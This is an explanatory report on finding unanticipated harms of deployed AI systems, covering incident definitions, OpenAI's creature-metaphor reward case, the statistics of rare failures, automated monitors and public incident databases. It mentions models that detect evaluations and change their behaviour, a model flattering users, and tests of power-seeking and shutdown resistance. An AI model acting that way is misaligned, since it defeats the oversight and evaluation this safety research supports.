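# Finding unanticipated side effects of deployed AI systems

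## What counts as an unanticipated effect, and why testing before release misses some

A side effect of an AI system is any effect that it was not built or deployed to produce. The term comes from medicine, where a drug that lowers blood pressure may also give some patients a cough. Developers test AI systems before release, but some side effects become apparent only once people use the systems. The search for these effects borrows heavily from drug safety, aviation and epidemiology. Companies, regulators, academics and volunteers each do part of it, by collecting reports of harm, searching stored conversations, or comparing people who use a system with people who do not. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) drew on three workshops and 87 papers for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They found wide agreement that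 somebody should monitor AI systems after release, but no mature methods for doing so, or even a shared vocabulary.

### Unintended and unanticipated

An effect can be unintended and still be anticipated. Developers of language models have warned for years that the models sometimes invent facts. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell nevertheless filed an emergency bankruptcy motion containing AI-generated legal errors, a case that *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) uses as a model entry. Nobody wanted the errors, but anyone who had read the warnings could have predicted that kind of error.

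In this report, an effect is unanticipated if nobody responsible for the system had listed it before deployment, even if somebody could have foreseen it. One example is ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in its metaphors, which began after OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025 and grew stronger in later models. OpenAI traced the habit to a training reward that was meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality but also favoured answers with creatures in them. In *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company wrote, "We unknowingly gave particularly high rewards for metaphors with creatures."

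*The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), by the sociologist Robert K. Merton, is the classic analysis. Merton warned against equating unforeseen consequences with bad ones, and he described two difficulties in studying them. It is hard to show that an action caused what followed, and people revise their purposes afterwards, like a rider who falls off his horse and says he was simply dismounting. Writing down the expected effects before release gives some protection against this kind of revision.

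Merton then asked why people fail to foresee what their actions will do, and gave five reasons:

- Ignorance. The same action can lead to a range of outcomes, and finding out which one to expect takes time and effort that people need for other things.
- Error, above all the assumption that what worked before will work again.
- What he called the "imperious immediacy of interest": someone wants the intended result so much that they do not look at the others.
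- Basic values. People who act because a principle demands it may never ask what follows. Merton's example was the Protestant ethic, whose discipline and thrift produced the wealth that later wore them away.
- Predictions that change what they predict. Marx forecast growing misery for workers, and the forecast helped workers to organise against it.

More research before release helps only when an effect would be missed through ignorance. A company that is in a hurry, or sure of its product's worth, can also fail to list an effect it could have known about, so the number of unanticipated effects depends partly on how hard anyone looks. There is some evidence that such oversights happen with AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems, and that methods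 for anticipating misuse of the most capable models remain immature.

### Incidents, hazards, near misses and signals

Much of the evidence comes from reports of single events, so it matters what counts as one. The AI Incident Database is a public archive of documents about harms involving AI. Its guide, by Atherton and McGregor, defines an *incident* as any event of alleged harm, or near harm, to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played an important part, even if it wasn't the main cause. Editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. They record a danger that has not yet produced such an event as an *issue*.

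The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, draws the line at actual harm. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an incident as an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm of one of these sorts:

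- harm to people's health, which includes mental health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

A *hazard*, on the OECD's definition, is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident.

The two schemes differ on the *near miss*, an event that could have caused harm but did not. Suppose a robot starts to move dangerously and a worker nearby cuts the power. The database's editors would count this as an incident, because something outside the system prevented the injury, while the OECD would count it as a hazard. Now suppose the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts itself down. The editors usually would not record even a near harm, because a built-in safeguard worked, but the OECD's wording seems broad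 enough to cover the event. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, also count near misses as incidents. In their scheme, a hazard is a condition inside the system, a "situation" arises when that condition meets the outside world, and a near miss or a harm may follow. They found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025, so anyone comparing two incident counts has to check how each treated near misses.

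A count also means little without the *exposure*, which Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, define as "the opportunity for harm to occur". It might be miles driven, conversations held or patients treated. They point out that a raw count mixes three quantities, which one can write as a product:

reports = exposure × harms per unit of exposure × share of harms that somebody reports

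If reports double in a year while use triples, the change in harms per use still depends on how readily people report harms. If they report as readily as before, harms per use have fallen by a third. If press attention has doubled the share of harms that people report, harms per use have fallen by two thirds.

Another problem is the *background rate*, which is how often the harm occurs without the AI system. Some people who confide in a chatbot would have harmed themselves anyway. Drug regulators face the same problem. The European Medicines Agency (EMA, 2022) reminds readers of its safety data that a patient's illness or another medicine may have caused the event a doctor reports.

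The word *signal* also comes from drug safety. *General information on signals in WHO Pharmaceuticals Newsletter*, from the Uppsala Monitoring Centre (UMC) in Sweden, gives the World Health Organization's definition: reported information on a possible causal link between a drug and an adverse event, where the link was previously unknown or incompletely documented. A signal usually requires more than one report. UMC, which works with the WHO on drug safety, treats a signal as a hypothesis that justifies further assessment. A signal can also concern a known side effect, for example by pointing to a group of patients at special risk, or a benefit, as UMC's *What is a signal?* explains. For AI, the word means much the same: a pattern in the data that suggests a possible new harm and still needs investigation.

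### Why testing before release misses effects

Tests before release catch a great deal, and the case for monitoring does not rest on their being badly done.

Testing before release covers too few conversations to reveal some rare failures. A failure that occurs once in a million conversations will almost certainly not appear in ten thousand test conversations, but a service that handles a hundred million conversations a day will produce it about a hundred times daily. Rao and colleagues add that AI outputs vary even when the input does not, so a prompt that passes a test once may still fail later.

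People also use systems in ways the tests did not include. Testers mostly work in controlled settings, whereas a released model is exposed to other software, odd instructions and users with their own purposes. OECD's *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that current evaluations often fail to predict real-world performance. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, which announced the safety report, states that some models can distinguish an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. This problem resembles Merton's self-defeating prediction, and adding more tests of the same kind does not help.

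Other harms can't be seen in any single case. A hiring tool might rank equally good applicants from one town slightly lower than the rest. Each ranking would look defensible, so a tester who checked them one at a time would pass them all. The bias would show only in a comparison across thousands of applicants. The goblins were missed in the same way. According to OpenAI, one "little goblin" was harmless, even charming, and no failing test pointed to the change.

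Finally, some effects take too long to appear in a test before release. An afternoon of testing cannot show how a year of daily use will affect a person's skills, habits or friendships. Mengesha and colleagues describe news reports of suicides by people who had confided in chatbots, often over thousands of messages, far more than an ordinary test includes. Effects can also build up slowly in the models themselves. OpenAI's models produced text that mentioned creatures, some of that text went into later training data, and the mentions became more frequent.

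Automated tests can cover more cases, and a gradual release to a small share of users can do so under more realistic conditions, though those users become test subjects. Neither method is much help in finding harms that appear only in a large population or after several years. Wei and Heim cite a stronger claim from normal accident theory, that severe accidents are inevitable over time in sufficiently complex systems. That may be right, but the argument is theoretical, and the limits described above would hold even if it were wrong.

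### How effects show themselves

The choice of method depends on how an effect would come to anyone's attention.

Some effects are sudden and traceable to one system, such as a robotaxi blocking an ambulance or the April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. People notice these effects, complain and can name the product, so user reports and incident databases work well for finding them.

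A rare effect can be as serious as a common one, but it is harder to notice because the cases are scattered. If a diagnostic tool misreads one unusual kind of scan, each hospital may see a single error and attribute it to bad luck. Investigators can look for rare effects by combining cases from many places, either through statistical analysis of pooled reports or through automated searches of usage records, which are a system's stored conversations and action logs.

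When an effect is spread thinly over many people, like the tilt in the hiring tool, there may be no single case that anyone would think to report. To find such effects, researchers need outcome studies, which compare groups of people or the same people before and after a system is introduced. Incident databases are poorly suited to this, partly by design. In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) call their own definition of an incident "eventy", and under the database's current guide, a study that reports a pattern without identifiable cases is classed as an issue rather than an incident. Mengesha and colleagues note that collections built from news over-represent acute, dramatic events reported in English and under-represent chronic and diffuse harm.

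Detecting slow effects, such as a gradual loss of skill among professionals who rely on a tool, requires outcome studies that run for years. If the effect has not yet appeared, it requires horizon scanning, an organised search for early signs. The OECD's definitions can cover slow effects, since Perset and Aranda recognise that small incidents can accumulate into a serious one and that harm can be prolonged. But the OECD's public monitor builds its records from clusters of news articles about the same event, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, and a slow decline seldom produces such a cluster.

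### From first sign to established effect

Whatever the method, investigators follow roughly the same steps after a first sign: notice, sort, investigate the cause, estimate how common the effect is, and add a test. The goblin affair is a useful example because OpenAI published most of these steps.

Users were the first to notice a problem, complaining that the new model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began checking the model's verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include those words. By OpenAI's count, ChatGPT was using "goblin" 175% more often and "gremlin" 52% more often than before the new model came out.

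Sorting means deciding whether a sign is new, real and serious enough to pursue. The AI Incident Database does this formally: its editors look for a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, harm or credible near harm, and adequate evidence. OpenAI's staff judged that mentions of goblins were not especially alarming and did not pursue them for some months. That was reasonable for a harmless word, but the same decision about a harmful pattern would have let it continue for months.

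The investigation began in earnest when goblin mentions rose more sharply with GPT-5.4. Staff found that the Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, so a Nerdy response contained, on average, about 78 times as many mentions as any other response. They then compared training outputs for the same tasks with and without the creature words, and found that the Nerdy reward tended to score the creature versions higher in 76.2% of the datasets they audited. As mentions grew during training under the Nerdy instructions, they grew by nearly the same proportion without them, which suggests that the habit had spread to ordinary conversations. The evidence is good but falls short of proof, because OpenAI describes removing the reward and filtering the training data but gives no results from a model trained after both changes. GPT-5.5, which had started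 training before anyone found the cause, showed the habit again even though it never had a Nerdy personality.

Drug regulators make this step formal. After UMC detects a signal, it does what it calls causality assessment, and shares the result with member countries only if the link looks credible. National regulators may then investigate further, change the information for patients, issue a warning or withdraw the drug.

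Investigators also need to measure how common the effect is. A 175% rise in the use of a word is relative, and could take the word from very rare to rare. Deciding what to do about a real harm requires the number of cases per thousand or per million uses, and the background rate for comparison. The order of the steps can vary, and OpenAI counted early and looked for the cause later. The last step is to report the finding to the developers, who can then add the effect to the list of those they test for. Rao and colleagues expect results from monitoring to improve testing before release, and OpenAI's investigation produced new tools for auditing its models' behaviour.

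### Watching for listed harms and looking for unlisted ones

Analysts can track a harm by counting how often it occurs, but they have to name it first. Mengesha and colleagues propose a template for these counts: among a given group of people, systems or conversations, with a given opportunity for harm, how many harmful events occur in a given period? Their example is the number of conversations per year in which a US user seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them. Once the harm is defined, a team can label examples, build a detector, and measure its recall (the share of real cases it finds) and precision (the share of flagged cases that are real).

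A harm that nobody has identified has no labelled examples, so nobody can say what share of the cases a search has missed. A dashboard can show only whether the harms it tracks are occurring. People looking for other effects have to ask looser questions, such as what has changed since the last release or which user complaints fit no existing category, and they must expect most of the answers to reveal nothing new. Rao and colleagues list checking that a system works as expected and identifying unexpected consequences as separate purposes of monitoring.

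Noticing one effect by chance can lead to a search that finds related ones. OpenAI included "goblin" in its count because one researcher had happened to come across a few uses of the word. Once staff knew to look for creatures, they searched GPT-5.5's training data and also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most uses of "frog" turned out to be legitimate.

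## The statistics of rare harms

ChatGPT's goblins turned up in so many conversations that they were easy to count once somebody thought of counting them. Many serious harms are far rarer, and a few results from statistics limit how soon any method can find them.

### What a clean test can rule out

Suppose a developer runs n test conversations and none of them shows a particular harm. If the harm occurs in a share p of all conversations, each test has a chance of 1 − p of coming out clean, and n independent tests all come out clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a completely clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

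(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. So np ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

If a harm never appears in n independent tests, the 95% upper confidence bound on its rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a guide to planning small medical trials, gives the exact bound as 1 − 0.05^(1/n). The two bounds hardly differ beyond about 30 tests. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

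Ten thousand clean tests therefore put the upper bound at 3 in 10,000, or 300,000 cases in a billion conversations, though the true number may be much lower, or zero. Lowering the bound to one expected case in a billion conversations would take three billion clean tests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) replayed real ChatGPT conversations through unreleased models, but still set their threshold for detecting a new behaviour at about 0.003%, or 30,000 cases in a billion.

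The rule can also be used to calculate how many people to watch. An earlier study of a Chinese herbal injection had found adverse reactions in 0.079% of patients. *Safety and Effectiveness of Motherwort Injection for Hemostasis and Menstrual Regulation*, the plan for a larger study, calculates that about 3,800 patients would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one reaction. The planners chose to enrol 20,000 because they also wanted to estimate the rate and look for risk factors, and a single case would help little with either.

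The calculation assumes that testers recognise the harm whenever it occurs. If they catch only half the cases, the bound doubles to 6/n. When a medical study finds no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long.

The tests also have to be independent, and tests of language models often aren't. A developer who runs 100 prompts 100 times each has 10,000 results. But if each prompt either always fails or never does, those results cover only 100 cases, and the bound on the share of failing prompts is 3%. Failures do cluster this way. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) generated many versions of school mathematics problems by changing the names and numbers. In one problem about juggling balls, about 82% of the errors by gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model,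 occurred when one fraction in the problem was 2/7. A test set without that fraction would have missed most of the failures.

Measuring the rate of a rare failure is harder than setting an upper limit on it. Kim and colleagues calculate that estimating a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate takes about 10 million samples. They reduce this number by learning which inputs tend to fail, testing those more often, and reweighting the results to correct for the oversampling. In the best case, the method needed 156 times fewer model runs. It works only if some failures turn up early on to learn from, and Kim and colleagues had to leave out combinations of model and problem whose failures were too rare.

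Some side effects come to light only after a drug has gone on sale. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators tell companies to assign a frequency to such an effect by applying the rule of three to the earlier trials, not by using the rate at which doctors report it. If none of 3,000 trial patients had the effect, the assigned frequency is up to 1 in 1,000, even if only ten people in a million have reported it since. This can greatly overstate the risk, but the reporting rate could greatly understate it, because nobody knows how many cases go unreported.

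### Harms that also happen without the system

The rule of three applies to harms that a single case is enough to establish. Other harms, such as depression, have a background rate, so a single case among a system's users doesn't show that the system caused it. Investigators have to show that users suffer the harm more often than comparable people who don't use the system.

Let p₁ be the rate without the system and p₂ the rate with it. A standard approximation for the number of people needed in each group is

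n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, which is the chance of finding a difference when the system has no effect. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which is the chance of detecting the difference if it is real.

Suppose a harm affects 1 person in 1,000 without the system, and the system raises the rate by 10%, to 1.1 in 1,000. The first factor is about 7.85, the bracket is about 0.0021, and the difference squared is 0.0001², or one in a hundred million. The required sample is therefore about 1.6 million people per group. The system causes one extra case per 10,000 users. If the harm had no other cause, watching 30,000 users would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

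| Rate without the system | Effect of the system | People needed per group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10 | 10% rise | 15,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% rise | 1.6 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | doubling | 23,500 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10% rise | 165 million |

Halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of people needed, because the formula divides by the square of the difference. *Protocol for evaluation of the cost-effectiveness of ePrescribing systems*, a plan for studying electronic prescribing in hospitals, gives an example. Detecting a 40% fall in adverse events with 80% power would take 16,556 cases in total, and a 20% fall would take 71,988. Somebody would have to observe each case directly or read the notes, which the planners thought impossible, "or at least ruinously expensive". They thought it more practical to measure prescribing errors, which are much more common.

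If the background rate is well known, investigators don't need the second group and can compare the observed number of cases with the expected number. *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* describes how drug-safety staff calculate the probability of seeing at least the observed number of cases by chance, given the background rate and the number of patients exposed. With 5 cases expected and 12 observed, that probability is about 0.5%. They then repeat the calculation with the observed cases multiplied by as much as 10, to allow for under-reporting. This can reverse the conclusion. Three reports against five expected cases look reassuring, but if people report only one case in ten, the real number is about 30.

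### Why most alarms are false

A company with millions of conversations to check will usually use an automated monitor, but rare harms cause problems even when the monitor is good.

Suppose 1 conversation in 100,000 contains a certain harm, and the monitor catches 90% of these but also wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations. Ten million conversations would then include 100 real cases, and the monitor would flag 90 of them. It would also flag about 10,000 of the 9,999,900 harmless conversations. Of roughly 10,090 flags, 90 would be real, so the precision is 0.9%. Someone who read 500 flagged conversations would find four or five real cases.

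The number of flags is also a poor guide to whether the harm is increasing. If the harm doubled, the monitor would flag another 90 conversations, but chance alone typically moves a count of 10,000 up or down by about 100. To see the change, somebody has to separate the real cases from the false alarms.

One remedy is to pass every flagged conversation to a second monitor. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, it would keep 81 of the real cases and only about 10 of the false alarms, for a precision of 89%. Independence is hard to achieve, however, because a conversation that confuses one language model may well confuse another.

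Finding out what the monitor misses is harder. The 10 cases it missed are among almost 10 million conversations it passed as harmless, about one in a million. Reading 10,000 of those at random would almost certainly turn up none. A team therefore has to estimate recall from examples it has written or collected, which may not resemble the cases the monitor misses.

Monitoring many harms at once also produces more false alarms. With 200 harms and a 5% significance level, about ten will appear to rise by chance in any given period. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* that monitoring of medical AI should consist of formal tests with stated rates of false alarms and misses, including methods that limit false alarms across many tests. They cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered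 with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after release. Their proposal needs data that hospitals often lack, because the correct diagnosis may arrive late or never.

### Estimating how much nobody has seen

The calculations so far concern a harm that somebody has already defined. Another method estimates what share of future reports will be of kinds that nobody has seen yet. Alan Turing devised it while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. Turing had shown Good a simple justification, but Good later forgot the details, according to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025).

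Suppose analysts have sorted 500 reports of harm into kinds, and 40 of the kinds have only one report each. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next report is of a new kind is

kinds seen exactly once / number of reports = 40/500 = 8%

This works because, if the reports are independent draws from an unchanging source, any of the 500 could equally well have come last. The last report was of a new kind exactly when no other report shares its kind, which is true of 40 of the 500. So the chance that the 500th report was of a new kind was about 8%, and the chance for the 501st is almost the same. *Forking* (2026) gives the algebra. A kind with probability p first appears at draw n + 1 with probability p(1 − p)ⁿ, and it appears exactly once in n + 1 draws with probability (n + 1)p(1 − p)ⁿ. The first probability is the second divided by n + 1, and the same is true of their sums over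 all kinds.

Reports about AI systems break both assumptions. A news story about one kind of harm prompts other people to report the same thing, so the reports aren't independent. These repeat reports add to the total without adding kinds seen only once, which makes the estimate too low. The source also changes, because companies keep replacing their models and people find new uses for them. An 8% estimate from last year's reports doesn't cover a kind of harm that arrived with this year's model. Analysts can reduce these problems by removing duplicates and making a new estimate after each major release, though each estimate is then less precise because it uses fewer reports.

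The answer also depends on how finely the analysts divide the kinds. "Bad medical advice" might be one kind or fifty. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, apply Good–Turing reasoning to the situations an AI system meets in use. In one dataset from wearable motion sensors, they first counted 14 kinds of activity. Splitting these by sensor tilt and movement intensity gave 78 kinds, and a larger share of the situations then had too few examples. Two teams can compare their estimates only if they use the same categories.

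Even under ideal conditions, the 8% refers to reports, not harms. A kind of harm that nobody reports, because the victims don't notice it or don't connect it with AI, doesn't affect the estimate. The figure also doesn't show what the unseen kinds are, how serious they are, or how many there are. It is more useful for deciding when to stop reading. If almost every kind in a large collection has turned up many times, more reports from the same source will probably add little, and the analysts should look elsewhere.

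### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

If someone has named a harm, testers can sometimes do better than the rule of three. Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at the AI company Anthropic, found a way to learn more from tests in which nothing went wrong (*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 2025).

Because a model's answers to the same query vary, one response shows only whether the model failed on that occasion. Jones and colleagues use a query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a response to it will show the behaviour being studied. Two queries that have produced only refusals can have very different elicitation probabilities. Much of the risk after release comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so the researchers forecast how high the maximum will rise as the number of queries grows.

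1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each query in a test set of, say, 1,000.
2. Convert each probability into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, estimate S(ψ), the share of all queries that would score higher. For the highest of 1,000 scores this is about 1 in 1,000, and for the tenth highest about 10 in 1,000.
4. Fit a straight line to these ten points by ordinary least squares: ln S(ψ) = aψ + b. The slope a is negative, since fewer queries reach higher scores.
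5. Extend the line. The score that one query in n exceeds has S = 1/n, so it is Q(n) = −(ln n + b)/a. Converting back gives the forecast probability, exp(−exp(−Q(n))).

(The paper prints a minus sign before b in the last step, apparently by mistake, since the line above it leads to a plus.)

The forecasts can climb quickly. Suppose, for example, that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁵ and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻³. The exponent has shrunk in size from 5 to 3, a factor of 0.6. If the line stays straight, the exponent shrinks by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in queries. One query in 10,000 should then exceed 10^−1.8, or 1.6%, and one in 100,000 should exceed 10^−1.08, about 8%. A developer who tried each of the 1,000 test queries once would probably have seen no failure.

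The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extreme events such as record floods. The highest values in large samples from many distributions follow one of three patterns. In one, the Gumbel pattern, the logarithm of S falls in a straight line. Jones and colleagues offer only an intuitive reason to expect this pattern in language models, so the method should be judged by how well it forecasts.

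They tested it mainly on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast what would happen in sets of 10,000 or more. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, or of a keyword in it. For comparison, they fitted a log-normal model, which uses all the scores, not just the top ten. The table gives the average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

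| What they forecast | Jones and colleagues' method | Log-normal model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest elicitation probability among the queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen probability | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one failure, one response per query | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, but 72% of the forecasts of the highest probability came within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the others must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Forecasts that are too low matter most for safety. The method underestimated 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal model. An unbiased method would underestimate half the time, so this one tended to overestimate, which is the safer error.

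In a smaller and more realistic trial, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 responses to each query from Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, and checked whether they contained key information. The average error in the highest probability fell to 0.17, which means the forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5, although they extended only to 10,000 queries. On multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist shutdown, the average error was 0.06. They warn that such answers may not match what a model does in more open situations.

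In all of these tests, the evaluation queries and the "deployment" queries came from the same source. The simulated deployments were at most about a thousand times larger than the test sets, whereas a real deployment can be millions of times larger.

### How the forecasts have held up

In the hardest test so far, Schwarzer and Niekum (*Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, 2026) applied the method to real user prompts labeled toxic in a public collection. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested.

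Their analysis suggests why the earlier results looked better. Random error in the ten highest scores tends to make the forecast slightly too high, which fits the 34% figure. But if the deployment includes a rare kind of query that the test set lacks, the line describes only the common kinds and the forecast can be far too low. Jones and colleagues generated the queries for each substance from one set of instructions, so they were probably more alike than real users' prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself so that its worst failures fall on the line. This cut the squared error of the forecasts by factors of 14 to 60 in their two main experiments. But a model can also become more predictable by becoming worse. In one run without safeguards, the highest chance that the model would leak a secret password rose from 11% to over 50%.

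Another extension measures elicitation probabilities with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than asking the original model repeatedly. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) alter a model so that it gives harmful answers more readily, sample from the altered version, and reweight the results to estimate the original model's probabilities. The method requires access to the model's weights. They also found that an innocent rewording of a question could greatly change the risk. Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model, had about a 1 in 8 million chance of giving a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but a 28% chance when the question was paraphrased.

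Angell and colleagues report that their measurements also predict the worst case among unseen queries. They tested this by randomly splitting paraphrases of 309 questions, 30% for evaluation and 70% for deployment. The test was fairly easy, because the deployment set was little more than twice the size of the evaluation set and contained mostly rewordings of the same questions.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare failures in stages. For example, they find the prompts that produce the most extreme tenth of responses, then search near those prompts for the most extreme tenth again. They multiply the probabilities from each stage, so three stages reach an event with a probability of 1 in 1,000. They needed as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models produce extremely long answers.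 However, they generated the prompts artificially, and they caution that the results are useful for comparing models but don't estimate how often real users would encounter the problem.

All these forecasts need a rule for deciding whether a response shows the behaviour. Jones and colleagues had to write down the harmful sentences and keywords first, and Schwarzer and Niekum needed a list of offensive words. The methods can therefore show that a known kind of failure will probably appear after release even though no test has produced it, but they can't reveal a kind that nobody has thought of. For example, nobody at OpenAI had a reason to measure the elicitation probability of "goblin" before GPT-5.1 came out.

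## Public databases of AI incidents

News reports can reveal harms that nobody had listed, because journalists can notice that something has gone wrong without a detector or a set of keywords. Several organisations collect such reports in public databases. Sean McGregor began work on the best known of these, the AI Incident Database, in late 2018. According to a note on its site, aviation and nuclear power already kept systematic records of their failures, but AI companies were repeating the same mistakes because they had no shared record.

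### From event to entry

On 9 November 2026 the Japanese city of Toyooka began a trial of a self-driving bus. At 11:31 that morning, with passengers on board, the bus detected a large oncoming vehicle, swerved left to avoid it and hit a stone wall. The crash injured nobody. The city published a notice suspending the service, and within a week the AI Incident Database listed the accident as Incident 1825.

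Anyone can submit a link to the database through a web form, and an editor reviews it before it appears. Most links lead to news articles, but the editors also accept official notices. This notice gave the time and place, described what the bus did and reported a collision, which covers most of what the editors look for. The city was still investigating the cause, but the editors don't wait for investigations to finish. Contributors need only a "plausible argument" that harm occurred, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025).

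If newspapers later cover the same crash, the editors add those articles to the existing entry, according to TIME magazine. In March 2025 the database held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports, with 1 to 58 reports per incident. Richards and colleagues advise against treating the number of reports as a measure of public attention. One prolific submitter told them that the search for more articles stopped when new ones added nothing interesting or when time ran out.

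Merging reports into incidents is harder when a harm repeats or continues for a long time. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Nobody knows exactly when the algorithm began to influence decisions, and the harm to families whose children went into foster care has no clear end. The database's editors could treat the whole scandal as one incident or each family's case as a separate one. When a system fails many people in nearly the same way, the editors have proposed recording the later cases as "variants" of the first.

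The last step is classification. Every entry names the alleged developer, deployer and victims, where known. Researchers have added more detailed labels to some entries. One scheme, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), separates tangible harms, such as injury or financial loss, from intangible ones. It also separates harms that have occurred from those that might occur. When Paeth and colleagues wrote their paper, CSET's labels covered 214 of more than 750 incidents. A second scheme, which records the likely technical cause of each failure, covered 188.

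### The other collections

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) runs a tracker that uses language models to classify the AI Incident Database's reports under five schemes, which lets MIT relabel the whole collection whenever a scheme changes. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study that compared eight models with expert reviewers. The tracker adds labels but no new incidents, so it has the same gaps as the database.

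The OECD's monitor also automates the collection. A commercial service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups articles on the same occurrence into "events". About 1,000 events a day concern AI. According to the OECD, a small language model discards those that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify the individual articles, and the event gets the label that most of its articles received. Another model writes the summary from three articles and checks for similar events already in the collection. Articles that appear more than four days after an event are likely to become a separate entry, so a long-running story may be counted more than once. The OECD doesn't independently verify the news it collects.

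The OECD says its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* gains between 10 and 30 entries a day. In early December 2026 it contained about 19,565 incidents and hazards, but many involved no harm. Of 17 entries dated 1 and 2 December, nine were hazards, and seven of those were warnings or advice, such as Elon Musk warning of human extinction and the Greek prime minister talking to students about deepfakes.

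The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository is closer in method to the AI Incident Database. Members of the public submit cases and reviewers check them. AIAAIC describes it as an independent, public-interest initiative. The repository also includes controversies, such as scientific journals publishing papers with AI-written introductions. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, place that case outside the OECD's definition of an incident. They found that the repository and the AI Incident Database shared only six data fields, which makes the two hard to combine.

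| Collection | Where entries come from | Who sorts them | Size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Incident Database | Links from the public and editors, mostly to news | Human editors | Incident numbers up to 1828, November 2026 |
| OECD monitor | Automatic collection of news | Language models | About 19,565 incidents and hazards, December 2026 |
| AIAAIC repository | Submissions from the public | Human reviewers | 905 entries, May 2024 |
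| MIT tracker | The AI Incident Database | Language models | Same incidents as its source |

The AI Incident Database has grown quickly, from 657 incidents in May 2024 to 962 in March 2025. Its editors assigned 466 new incident numbers in the year from August 2025, from 1153 in Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2025) to 1618 in Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026). They assigned 101 of these in the first three months and 148 in the last three, then added about 210 more by mid-November 2026. These figures reflect when the editors added incidents, which may be years after the events. Counts by year of occurrence therefore keep changing, as Our World in Data, a research website, notes beside its chart *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies*.

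### What one case can establish

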